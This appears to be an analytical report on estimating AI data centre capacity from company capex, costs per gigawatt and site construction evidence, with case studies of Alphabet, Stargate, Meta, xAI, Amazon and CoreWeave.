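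Alphabet's split for the third quarter is easier to use because it groups networking with servers, as Epoch AI does. Applying its 65% and 35% to the full $205 billion gives $133 billion for equipment and $72 billion for buildings. At $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for equipment and $12 billion for buildings, that pays for 5.1 GW of equipment and 6.0 GW of buildings. The gap narrows to 0.9 GW, although one quarter's split may not hold for the whole year.

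All of these costs are for Nvidia systems, but Alphabet also installs its own TPUs, which could close the remaining gap. Bernstein estimated that racks of custom chips reduce the total cost of a data centre by about 19%, mainly because their suppliers earn lower profit margins than Nvidia. It also said the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks, which implies a saving of only 16%. If either saving came entirely from equipment, equipment would cost $19–20 billion per gigawatt instead of $26 billion. If Alphabet bought only TPUs, $133 billion would equip about 7 GW, more than its new buildings could hold. Equipment and buildings would match if TPUs made up a little over half of the new capacity.

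Alphabet's buildings budget also understates the space available to it, because the company mostly builds its own data centres but leases some as well.

The $205 billion is itself optimistic. Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first three quarters. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company would need to spend another $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the top of its range, or $63 billion to reach the bottom. Those amounts are 42% and 23% more than the $51.4 billion it spent in the third quarter. Spending grew by 26% from the first quarter to the second and by 14% from the second to the third, so the bottom of the range looks more likely. Using the bottom figure, $195 billion, would lower every result by about 5%.

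The calculation so far also treats all of Alphabet's spending as AI infrastructure. Subtracting offices and ordinary servers leaves the $83 billion to $114 billion of AI equipment estimated earlier. If half of the new capacity uses TPUs, equipment costs about $23 billion per gigawatt, so that budget pays for 3.6 to 5.0 GW of IT power. The simple estimate of 4.7 GW falls within this range only because pricing TPUs too high partly offsets counting equipment that isn't for AI.

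Some TPUs won't appear in Alphabet's capex because Google Cloud now sells complete TPU systems to customers. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Rijo notes that the company's results don't explain the increase. If much of it is TPU systems awaiting sale, those chips will run in other companies' data centres, and an industry forecast should count them in the buyers' spending.

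### How much each assumption matters

The next table shows how many gigawatts of capacity $100 billion of spending on complete AI data centres buys. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per GW of IT power | IT power bought with $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's current estimate | $38bn | 2.6 GW |
| All Vera Rubin, at Foxconn's cost | $47–53bn | 1.9–2.1 GW |
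| All custom chips | $31–32bn | 3.1–3.2 GW |
| On-site power generation | $41–42bn | 2.4–2.5 GW |
| Equipment prices 23% higher | $44bn | 2.3 GW |

The choice of chip matters most. A company that buys custom chips could get about 50% more megawatts per dollar than one that buys only Rubin systems. It would not necessarily get more compute, since chips differ in how much computing they do per watt.

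On-site generation has a fairly small effect on capex per gigawatt. Epoch AI's model assumes that a site takes all its electricity from the grid. The consultancy McKinsey assumed $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). A power plant has to supply the whole facility, so at a PUE of 1.2 this adds $2.6 billion to $3.8 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Adding the full amount to Bernstein's estimate would double-count some of it, because that estimate already includes about 6% for generators and turbines. If another company owns the plant and sells the electricity, the data centre owner's capex won't include the cost.

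Location mainly affects the cost of the building. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt for construction in China, about half of Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt. Forecasters should therefore not apply Epoch AI's figure to Chinese companies.

### Higher prices without more megawatts

Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its April capex forecast of $190 billion to higher component prices. Dividing that $25 billion by $38 billion per gigawatt would add about 0.7 GW that Microsoft had no plans to build. If equipment is 70% of Microsoft's capex and the whole increase fell on it, equipment prices rose by about 23%, the figure in the table. Raising Epoch AI's $26 billion equipment cost by 23% gives $32 billion, for a total of $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

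Memory in AI servers can explain only part of such a rise unless its price increased about fivefold. According to Bernstein, memory makers received 3–4% of the cost of an AI data centre in late 2025, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Doubling the price of memory would raise the total by the same 3–4%, compared with the 15% that separates $165 billion from $190 billion. But suppliers may have added their own margins to the higher memory costs, and Microsoft also buys ordinary servers and storage systems, in which memory probably makes up more of the cost.

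Large increases in the price of electrical equipment add little to the total cost of a data centre. Groww reports that transformer prices have risen by 77–95% since 2019. Transformers are about 5% of Bernstein's total, or $1.75 billion per gigawatt, so at 2019 prices they would have cost $0.9 billion to $1 billion. The increase has therefore added roughly 2% to the cost of the data centre.

Alphabet's guidance shows how easily prices could account for a large revision. The company started the year with a range of $175 billion to $185 billion, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), and by July had raised both ends by $20 billion. Suppose that its construction plans never changed, that equipment was 65% of the original budget, and that equipment prices rose by 17%:

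| | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of guidance | $180bn | $200bn |
| Equipment | $117bn | $137bn |
| Buildings | $63bn | $63bn |
| Equipment cost per GW of IT power | $26.0bn | $30.4bn |
| Capacity equipped | 4.5 GW | 4.5 GW |

In this hypothetical case, a forecaster who kept using $26 billion per gigawatt would get 5.3 GW in July and report an increase of 0.8 GW. Prices probably don't explain the whole revision, since S&P Global describes Alphabet as expanding its data centres and its stock of TPUs and GPUs to meet growing demand.

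When a company raises its guidance, a forecaster should therefore check whether it also explained the effect of prices, as Microsoft did, or changed its power target to match, which CoreWeave did not do in November. If the company did neither, the forecaster can reasonably calculate the added capacity at both the old and new equipment costs and treat the results as a range.

The choice of price also affects the industry total. The $300 billion to $430 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will spend on AI equipment in 2026 pays for 12 to 17 GW of IT power at $26 billion per gigawatt, but only 9 to 13 GW at $32 billion. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* cites industry estimates that GPU deployments alone will require about 12 GW of data centre capacity in 2026, double the 2025 figure. The 12 GW estimate is consistent with both ranges, but only as a loose check,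 because it includes GPUs that other companies buy and excludes TPUs and Trainium chips.

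## Judging which announced gigawatts will arrive, and when

A capital budget shows how many gigawatts a company can pay for, but whether they run by a given date depends on buildings and power supplies. Forecasters therefore also have to look at the sites that companies have announced, though announcements alone are a poor guide. In February 2026, developers planned to complete 140 data centre projects with 16 GW of capacity by the end of the year, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sightline Climate, the research firm that compiled the list of projects, saw no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of that capacity.

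Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that broke ground the next day would have opened in February 2027 at the earliest. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the projects to run late or fall through. That range looks too low when measured by capacity, because 11 GW is more than two thirds of the total.

### Four classes of evidence

The table sorts announced capacity by the evidence behind it. The last column is a judgement based on the delivery records below.

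| Class | Evidence to look for | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on | Finished buildings and cooling in satellite images, heat in infrared video, the operator's count of chips or megawatts delivered | In full |
| Under construction, power secured | Roofs and chillers, a finished substation or turbines, air permits, completion dates in building filings | About 90%, three months after the scheduled date |
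| Contracted | Leases, utility agreements, chip orders, loans | Nothing for a year, then about half, a year late |
| Announced only | Press releases and planned totals | Nothing for 18 months, then 10% to 20% |

Even the figures for capacity already switched on are usually estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW could therefore easily have 750 MW or 1,300 MW. Chip counts give better estimates than cooling equipment, whose real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model gives, depending on fan speed.

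Companies also use the word "operational" loosely. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes Amazon's New Carlisle campus as fully operational in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

For a site under construction, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, or longer if it can't see cooling and power equipment. Builders in Texas file expected completion dates with the state, and Epoch AI adds six months to those for installation and commissioning. These allowances matter because builders' schedules are unreliable. TechSpot reports that only about half of recent projects are meeting their completion targets. *Analytics group signals possible delays*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the satellite analysis firm SynMax found 40% of AI data centre construction sites at risk of delay, though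 the companies involved deny it.

A contract shows that somebody has agreed to pay, but it doesn't speed up construction, and it may cover less capacity than the headline figure. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). On the same day, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gave 8 GW for what appears to be the same campus, and 4.25 GW for its first phase, which Nvidia is backing with a guarantee. The two totals would be consistent if 10 GW is facility power and 8 GW is IT power, at a PUE of 1.25. A forecaster should start from the 4.25 GW and count none of it until construction is visible.

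Most capacity that companies have only announced remains unbuilt for a long time. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites a construction database in which 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90%, had not reached the execution stage.

Comparing an announced budget with typical costs per gigawatt can show what the budget leaves out. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) puts the headline cost of OpenAI's planned 3.2 GW campus in Georgia at $30 billion, or $9.4 billion per gigawatt. A complete data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The Georgia figure is much closer to the $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt that Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives for an empty building with power. The $30 billion therefore probably excludes the chips, which would still need funding.

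### Four sites that were due to reach a gigawatt in 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five large sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Four of them have detailed records to compare with the forecast. The fifth, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, was a borderline case.

| Site | First land clearing | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
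| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |
| Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 14 months |

Epoch AI's site records give IT power, so the later estimates depend on converting it to facility power. The assumed peak PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power, is 1.2 for Amazon's New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus, and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene the ratio is 1.46, based on Epoch AI's figures of 1.2 GW of facility power and 824 MW of IT power for the whole site.

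Construction was well under way at all four sites when Epoch AI made its forecast, but all four missed it. This is partly because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have reached it. Adding about three months would have roughly corrected the dates for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, but not for Prometheus, where the power supply was not ready.

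The next table shows the IT power running at each site, with Meta's Hyperion added.

| Site | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 | Early November 2026 | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 626 MW | 910 MW | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, March 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 946 MW | 946 MW | 1,531 MW, February 2027 |
| Abilene | 206 MW | 412 MW | 824 MW | 824 MW, complete |
| Prometheus | 76 MW | 368 MW | 471 MW | 1,022 MW, July 2028 |
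| Hyperion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,064 MW, late 2029 |
| Total | 1,147 MW | 2,636 MW | 3,278 MW | 7,366 MW |

#### New Carlisle

Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them. The announced size is 2.2 GW. If that figure refers to facility power, it matches the 1,925 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Cleanview's own satellite analysis also shows the site passing 1 GW in March 2026.

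Build times from different sources are comparable only if they start from the same event. DataCenterNews counts from September 2024 and reports that the first seven buildings took seven months. Epoch AI saw land clearing in February 2024 and has the same buildings running by June 2025, 16 months later.

Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle show that projections can slip even late in construction. Around June 2026, Epoch AI expected the site's next capacity increase that same month. It later moved the date to October because the cooling units next to the new buildings were unfinished. The remaining 14 buildings had only foundations in May 2026, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them before March 2028.

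#### Colossus 2

xAI, now part of SpaceX, projected that Colossus 2 would take 12 months to reach 1 GW. It took between 13 and 16. That is still the fastest of the four, but xAI was extending an existing building and brought in gas turbines to power the site quickly, so it is a poor benchmark for a new campus.

The evidence for the size of Colossus 2 is unusually good, because SpaceX gave chip counts in the filing for its share sale. It reported about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets the 210 MW as server power, which implies 239 MW of IT power. Images of the cooling equipment are consistent with that.

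#### Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. It has eight buildings of 103 MW each. The first two opened quickly, the first 16 months after land clearing began. According to Cleanview, building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the next two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that these two started operating in late May, but Cleanview, citing the builder Crusoe, reports that they were not online in June.

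Satellite images had suggested an earlier date. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power, with four buildings running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is only two buildings, half the number in the April estimate. In September, Oracle told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, which is the firmest figure for Abilene. The last two buildings will likely bring the total to 824 MW, but their timing is estimated from the pace of earlier buildings, and Oracle gave no date for them.

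Capacity may also fail after it is switched on. Cleanview cites a report that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

#### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta put up weatherproof tents at Prometheus to house chips sooner than ordinary buildings would allow, but the tents were ready before the gas plants that power them. Around June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 680,000 H100e on 18 May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, gives 419,000 for the same date and describes several tents as structurally complete but not operating.

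Infrared video of one group of six tents on 31 August showed warm roof vents on four of them, and turbines with 69% of the adjacent power plant's rated capacity were running. Twelve more tents looked finished but had no power, so they could not yet run. Epoch AI expects six of these to start when a second gas plant does, at the end of November 2026, and the other six when a third plant does, in mid-2028.

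Hyperion, in Louisiana, will take much longer. Meta began grading the land in late 2024, and Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center* lists a first phase of 1.5 GW for 2027. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that this phase would start in January 2028. In early November 2026, it projected 1,632 MW at the site in 2028, but by the end of the month Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* had changed this to 2,064 MW in late 2029. The projected capacity rose while the completion date moved back, so a forecaster who tracked only gigawatts would have seen the increase and missed the delay.

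### The rest of Stargate

In September 2025, Stargate's partners had planned 7 GW and expected to have 10 GW committed by the end of the year, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). The article places 5.5 GW at Abilene alone, more than four times the site's size, so even the location of announced gigawatts needs checking.

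By April 2026, Epoch AI could see activity at seven US sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power in total. Only Abilene was running. Five of the other six had a projected completion date of late 2028, and the sixth, in Lordstown, Ohio, had none. OpenAI had said that Lordstown and the site in Milam County, Texas, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. MEED reports that in December 2025 Oracle delayed several of its OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028, so a one-year delay is a reasonable starting assumption for sites that have contracts but little construction.

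OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the 900 MW next door. This lowers a forecast for OpenAI but leaves an industry forecast unchanged. No other company is on record as taking over the plans that Stargate halted in the UK and Norway, so those should come out of both forecasts.

### Applying the classes

For a chosen date, the forecaster adds up:

> expected power = power switched on + sum of (planned addition × chance that it is running by then)

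The five sites in the table had 3,278 MW running in early November 2026. Epoch AI projects another 585 MW at Colossus 2 in February 2027 and another 397 MW at Prometheus in steps up to July 2027. Even with three months added to those dates, all of it arrives in 2027. Counting the additions at 90% gives 884 MW, for a total of about 4.2 GW by the end of 2027. The next buildings at New Carlisle and all of Hyperion come after that.

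The same sites have a planned total of 7.4 GW. Counting all of it as 2027 capacity would overstate the result by about three quarters, even though every site is under construction. For the end of 2026, the three-month rule also excludes the 205 MW due at Prometheus on 30 November, leaving 3.3 GW.

The percentages are rough. The 90% for capacity under construction is based on large sites having run late but seldom stopped. The 10% to 20% for announced capacity starts from the tenth of 2025's projects that had reached execution and adds some allowance for those that will reach it later. The 50% for contracted capacity has the least evidence behind it, and a forecaster who knows the tenant, the lender and the utility should replace it.

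Dates for later phases call for more caution than dates for early ones. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the first phase was running by mid-April 2026, about a month later than Epoch AI had forecast. The expected date for full operation has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

### Company-wide targets

A forecaster can't check a company-wide target directly against satellite images, but can compare it with the company's past growth and with the sites that would have to supply it.

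OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have published its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 GW. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses 12 GW as an example, which would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold each year. That looks modest against the trend, since continued tripling would give 5.7 GW at the end of 2026 and 17 GW at the end of 2027.

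Reaching 12 GW in 2027 looks much harder given the supply of buildings, because OpenAI would have to add about 10 GW in two years. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted 23.1 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, for all customers and purposes, and 3.8 GW of new starts in that quarter. Five more quarters of starts at that pace would bring the total to about 42 GW. OpenAI would need about a quarter of that, compared with the 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute it used at the end of 2025. The seven Stargate sites together would not reach 12 GW, and most of them finish a year too late, so OpenAI would also need several gigawatts from Microsoft, Amazon and other clouds. OpenAI seems more likely to reach 12 GW in 2028 than in 2027.

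The nearer forecast is easier to believe. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI to have 5 GW to 6 GW at the end of 2026, and OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025. But Epoch AI also notes that GPU rental prices rose about 30%. If OpenAI paid the higher prices for all its compute, the tripled budget would buy only 2.3 times as much compute as in 2025, or about 4.4 GW if power grew in proportion.

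Amazon's figures are roughly 4 GW of power added in 2025 and a doubling by the end of 2027. Before using them, a forecaster has to establish what doubles. If it is the annual addition, Amazon would add about 8 GW in 2027. If it is total capacity, Amazon would have to add 5 GW a year if it had 10 GW at the end of 2025, or 7 GW a year if it had 14 GW. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS sales to grow 40% in each of the next two years. That would nearly double sales, which fits a doubling of total capacity better but doesn't settle the question.

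Spending offers a rough check. The $74 billion to $118 billion of AI equipment in Amazon's 2026 budget pays for 2.8 to 4.5 GW at Nvidia prices, or up to about 6 GW if it all goes to custom chips. Adding 8 GW in 2027 would need a much larger budget. New Carlisle will add little in 2027 because its next buildings open in 2028. Amazon's total also includes power for ordinary cloud servers, so none of these figures measures AI gigawatts alone.

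### Counting each gigawatt once

At Abilene, Crusoe constructed the buildings on Lancium's campus and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Crusoe can announce 1.2 GW built, Oracle 1.2 GW of cloud capacity and OpenAI 1.2 GW of compute. Adding the three announcements counts the same capacity three times and gives 3.6 GW. The duplicates may be hard to spot, because one company may quote 1.2 GW of facility power and another 824 MW of IT power.

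A forecaster can avoid double counting by keeping a list with one row for each building or phase, showing its IT power, builder, chip owner and user. The industry total is the sum of all the rows. A company's total includes only the rows in which it has one chosen role, which should be chip owner for cloud companies and user for AI developers. Adding Oracle's total to OpenAI's would count Abilene twice, because Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them.

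Some sites have several users. Anthropic, xAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so a forecaster has to divide its 946 MW among them. Anthropic also rents all of the older Colossus 1, which a forecaster could easily count twice by leaving it in xAI's total.

Company-wide targets go into the list last. If a company promises 10 GW and the list already contains 9 GW of its sites, only 1 GW is new, and it belongs in the announced-only class. Contracts with neoclouds also need to be checked for double counting. Stargate's 7 GW in September 2025 included projects with CoreWeave, so that figure already covered part of CoreWeave's contracted power. Arnold counted more than $100 billion in leases that hyperscalers signed with neoclouds in the six months to March 2026, so the overlap is large and growing.

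### Why sites run late

The delays grew during 2026. Blunt (2026), in *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule*, attributes them to supply backlogs, permit disputes and power availability.

#### Grid connection

In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection has grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking connection requests for a time. Many developers now generate their own power instead, and Stargate's builders plan to generate 6.8 GW this way. These developers still have to wait for turbines, pipelines and air permits. The most efficient type of gas turbine has lead times of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to a Stargate site in the state.

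On-site power has not been clearly faster than grid power. New Carlisle, which uses the grid, started less than four months before Abilene but passed 1 GW about eight months before it. A forecaster should therefore treat a planned on-site power plant as a second construction project with its own completion date, and use the later of the two dates.

#### Construction

Data centers compete for the same electrical equipment and workers. Transformers and similar equipment are a small part of the budget, but a site can't open without them. Photographs of installed chillers and a finished substation are therefore better evidence that a site will open than a large construction budget.

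#### Finance

A higher interest rate adds fairly little to the cost of a gigawatt. If a company borrows the full $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power, an extra percentage point of interest adds $380 million a year, about 4.5% of the $8.5 billion annual cost in Epoch AI's model. The bigger risk to a project is that lenders refuse to fund it, or ask for a guarantee that nobody will give.

Signs of that increased in late 2026. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus covers just over half of the 8 GW and came with a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, which suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay rent was not enough by itself. In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being. Arnold describes leases from hyperscalers as critical to neoclouds' project financing, but most run for five years, much less than the life of the assets. Even Amazon's shares fell 7% after its October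 results, as investors worried about its use of cash; its free cash flow has turned negative. Hyperscalers can still pay for what they have started, but sites that depend on the credit of a neocloud or an AI developer deserve a lower weight.

#### Local opposition

Opposition delays data centres mainly through permits. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who consider data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and OpenAI has offered commitments to residents near its Georgia site.

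Such measures usually affect projects that have not started. When Texas introduced a moratorium on data centre approvals, Industrial Info Resources, in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, expected little effect on the nearly $90 billion of construction already under way. But a site under construction may still need a permit for its power. For two months in autumn 2026, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County was well advanced, but its only permit covered 709 MW of generation, less than half of what it needs.

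Texas approved 2,582 MW for the campus on 19 November (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). Until then, most of the campus counted as contracted capacity, however complete the buildings looked. The permit moves it up a class, but the 620 gas engines still have to be delivered and started up. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has said she would pause all data centre permits until the state has new safeguards, so Texas sites that still lack a power permit in January 2027 may wait much longer.

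## Spreading a year-end power target over the quarters

CoreWeave's target of more than 1.85 GW is for the end of 2026, so a forecaster has to divide the year's addition among the four quarters to estimate how much power was running in the spring or summer. CoreWeave gives capex guidance for the coming quarter as well as for the year, so Epoch AI assumed that a quarter with a fifth of the year's spending would also bring a fifth of the year's new megawatts.

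### Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026

CoreWeave began 2026 with 850 MW of active power. Its guidance at the time was for about 1.7 GW at the end of the year, which left about 850 MW to add. It expected capex of $30 billion to $35 billion for the year and $6 billion to $7 billion for the first quarter. Pairing the bottom of one range with the top of the other gives the lowest and highest shares:

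> $6 billion ÷ $35 billion = 17%, or about 145 MW
>
> $7 billion ÷ $30 billion = 23%, or about 200 MW

The general formula is:

> megawatts added in a quarter = (year-end target − active power at the start of the year) × quarter's capex ÷ year's capex

Epoch AI treated every share between 17% and 23% as equally likely. The midpoints of the two guidance ranges give 20%, or 170 MW.

Epoch AI needed this number only to estimate how many chips CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025 but had not yet switched on. It assumed that CoreWeave buys chips about five weeks before they start running. The chips in storage at year-end would then be those due to start in the first five weeks of 2026, or about 40% of the first quarter's addition, which is 58 to 80 MW. An error of 50 MW in the first-quarter figure would change the result by only 20 MW, so a rough split was good enough.

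The formula assumes that a megawatt costs the same in every quarter, and that the company records the spending in the quarter it switches on the power. It also ignores retirements. A company that shuts down 50 MW of old machines has to install 900 MW to end the year 850 MW higher. Epoch AI assumed no retirements in 2026 because demand for older GPUs was strong. *CoreWeave (Trans)* (2026), Dolphin Research's summary of CoreWeave's August earnings call, supports this, reporting that the company had recently signed a contract running to 2029 for the A100, a GPU Nvidia launched in 2020.

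### How the split performed in 2026

The first-quarter estimate was right. CoreWeave reported more than 1 GW of active power at the end of March, up a little over 150 MW, and its capex of $6.8 billion was within its guidance. Dividing the 850 MW equally among the quarters would have given 212 MW for the first quarter, so using the capex figures improved the forecast.

CoreWeave then raised its guidance twice, in August (Dolphin Research) and in November (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026).

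| CoreWeave's guidance for 2026 | Early 2026 | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex for the year | $30–35bn | $35–39bn | $37–39bn |
| Capex for the current quarter | $6–7bn | $11.5–13.5bn | $6.4–8.4bn (implied) |
| Active power at year-end | about 1.7 GW | over 1.85 GW | over 1.85 GW |
| Power to add during the year | 850 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Capex per GW added | $35–41bn | $35–39bn | $37–39bn |

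In August, the midpoint of CoreWeave's capex range rose by 14% and the power it planned to add rose by 18%, so the two increased roughly in proportion. In November, CoreWeave raised only the bottom of the capex range, which moved the midpoint up by $1 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that pays for about 26 MW, which the existing target of "more than 1.85 GW" could cover. The unchanged power target is therefore weak evidence that CoreWeave was paying more for the same capacity.

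The next table repeats the split with the November guidance and the capex CoreWeave reported. This gives the method an advantage, because a forecaster at the start of the year would have had neither.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capex | Share of the year | Predicted addition | Actual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $6.8bn | 17–18% | 174–183 MW | just over 150 MW |
| April–June | $9.4bn | 24–25% | 240–253 MW | nearly 500 MW |
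| July–September | $14.5bn | 37–39% | 372–392 MW | just over 200 MW |
| October–December | $6.4–8.4bn (implied) | 17–21% | 172–214 MW | about 150 MW needed for the target |

The capex split gave half the actual addition for the second quarter and nearly double for the third. An equal split of 250 MW per quarter would have done about as well. If CoreWeave adds 150 MW in the last quarter, the errors for the four quarters add up to 500 MW for the equal split and about 510 MW for the capex split.

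The capex split is accurate enough for estimating how much computing CoreWeave can do in 2026. Its third-quarter error offsets most of its second-quarter error, so its average for the whole year, about 1,330 MW, is only 3% too low. But it could be badly wrong about what was running when a customer started a particular training run in July, because it puts active power at the end of June at about 1,275 MW, 15% below the actual 1,500 MW.

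### What CoreWeave counts as capex

Much of the mismatch comes from CoreWeave's unusual definition of capex. *Earnings Presentation Q2 2026* (2026) defines it as additions to property and equipment, including assets under finance leases, minus the change in construction in progress. Construction in progress means assets that a company has acquired but not yet put into service.

Suppose CoreWeave receives $1 billion of servers in May and puts them into service in July. In May, its property and equipment grows by $1 billion, but so does construction in progress, so capex is zero. In July, construction in progress falls by $1 billion and capex rises by the same amount. CoreWeave therefore records capex when equipment enters service, while Amazon records it when it pays cash.

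This should make CoreWeave's capex a better guide to active power than most companies' capex, but the two did not line up in the second quarter of 2026. According to Dolphin Research, about 300 of the quarter's 500 MW arrived in June, more than CoreWeave had added in any earlier full quarter. Much of the equipment behind that power was still in construction in progress on 30 June, and CoreWeave expected to transfer it early in the third quarter, so the power counted in the second quarter but much of the capex counted in the third.

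Moving megawatts to the quarter in which CoreWeave recorded the spending shows how much this explains. CoreWeave added about 850 MW in the first nine months. Dividing that in proportion to capex gives 188, 259 and 402 MW for the three quarters, compared with actual additions of 150, 500 and 200 MW. Moving 200 MW of the June capacity to the third quarter changes the actual figures to 150, 300 and 400 MW, which are close to the estimates. The 200 MW figure was chosen to fit, because CoreWeave did not say how much of the June equipment it had yet to transfer. Moving all 300 MW puts too much capacity in the third quarter but still removes more than half of the total error.

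The definition also changes how to interpret the deliveries that CoreWeave pulled forward in the third quarter. Global Data Center Hub says these deliveries are why capex reached $14.5 billion, above the guided range of $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion. Servers that merely reached a warehouse early would have stayed in construction in progress and added nothing to capex, so CoreWeave was probably delivering working capacity to customers early. EconoTimes likewise describes the November guidance as a plan to deploy infrastructure and deliver it to customers sooner.

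### Cash spending and construction in progress

The table below gives the figures for all seven quarters. CoreWeave (2026) reports the cash payments for the first half of each year. Capex and construction in progress for the third quarter of 2025 come from Alpha Spread. The other 2025 capex and power figures come from the company's presentations and Epoch AI. The change in construction in progress for the last quarter of 2025 is calculated from the balances at the start and end of that quarter.

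| Quarter | Active power at the end | Added | Capex | Change in construction in progress | Cash paid | Capex per GW added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 420 MW | 60 MW | $1.9bn | +$0.9bn | $1.4bn | $31bn |
| Q2 2025 | 470 MW | 50 MW | $2.9bn | about 0 | $2.5bn | $59bn |
| Q3 2025 | 590 MW | 120 MW | $1.9bn | +$2.8bn | | $16bn |
| Q4 2025 | 850 MW | 260 MW | $8.2bn | +$2.5bn | | $32bn |
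| Q1 2026 | over 1,000 MW | 150 MW | $6.8bn | +$0.2bn | $7.7bn | $45bn |
| Q2 2026 | 1,500 MW | 500 MW | $9.4bn | +$2.3bn | $6.4bn | $19bn |
| Q3 2026 | over 1,700 MW | 200 MW | $14.5bn | | $9.4bn | $73bn |

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave paid $9.4 billion in cash but reported $14.5 billion of capex. The June equipment probably accounts for much of the difference, because it counted as third-quarter capex no matter when CoreWeave paid for it. CoreWeave had also been receiving equipment faster than it paid for it. In the second quarter, its property and equipment, including construction in progress, grew by $11.7 billion, while it paid only $6.4 billion. At the end of June, it had $3.6 billion in accounts payable, up from $1.6 billion six months earlier.

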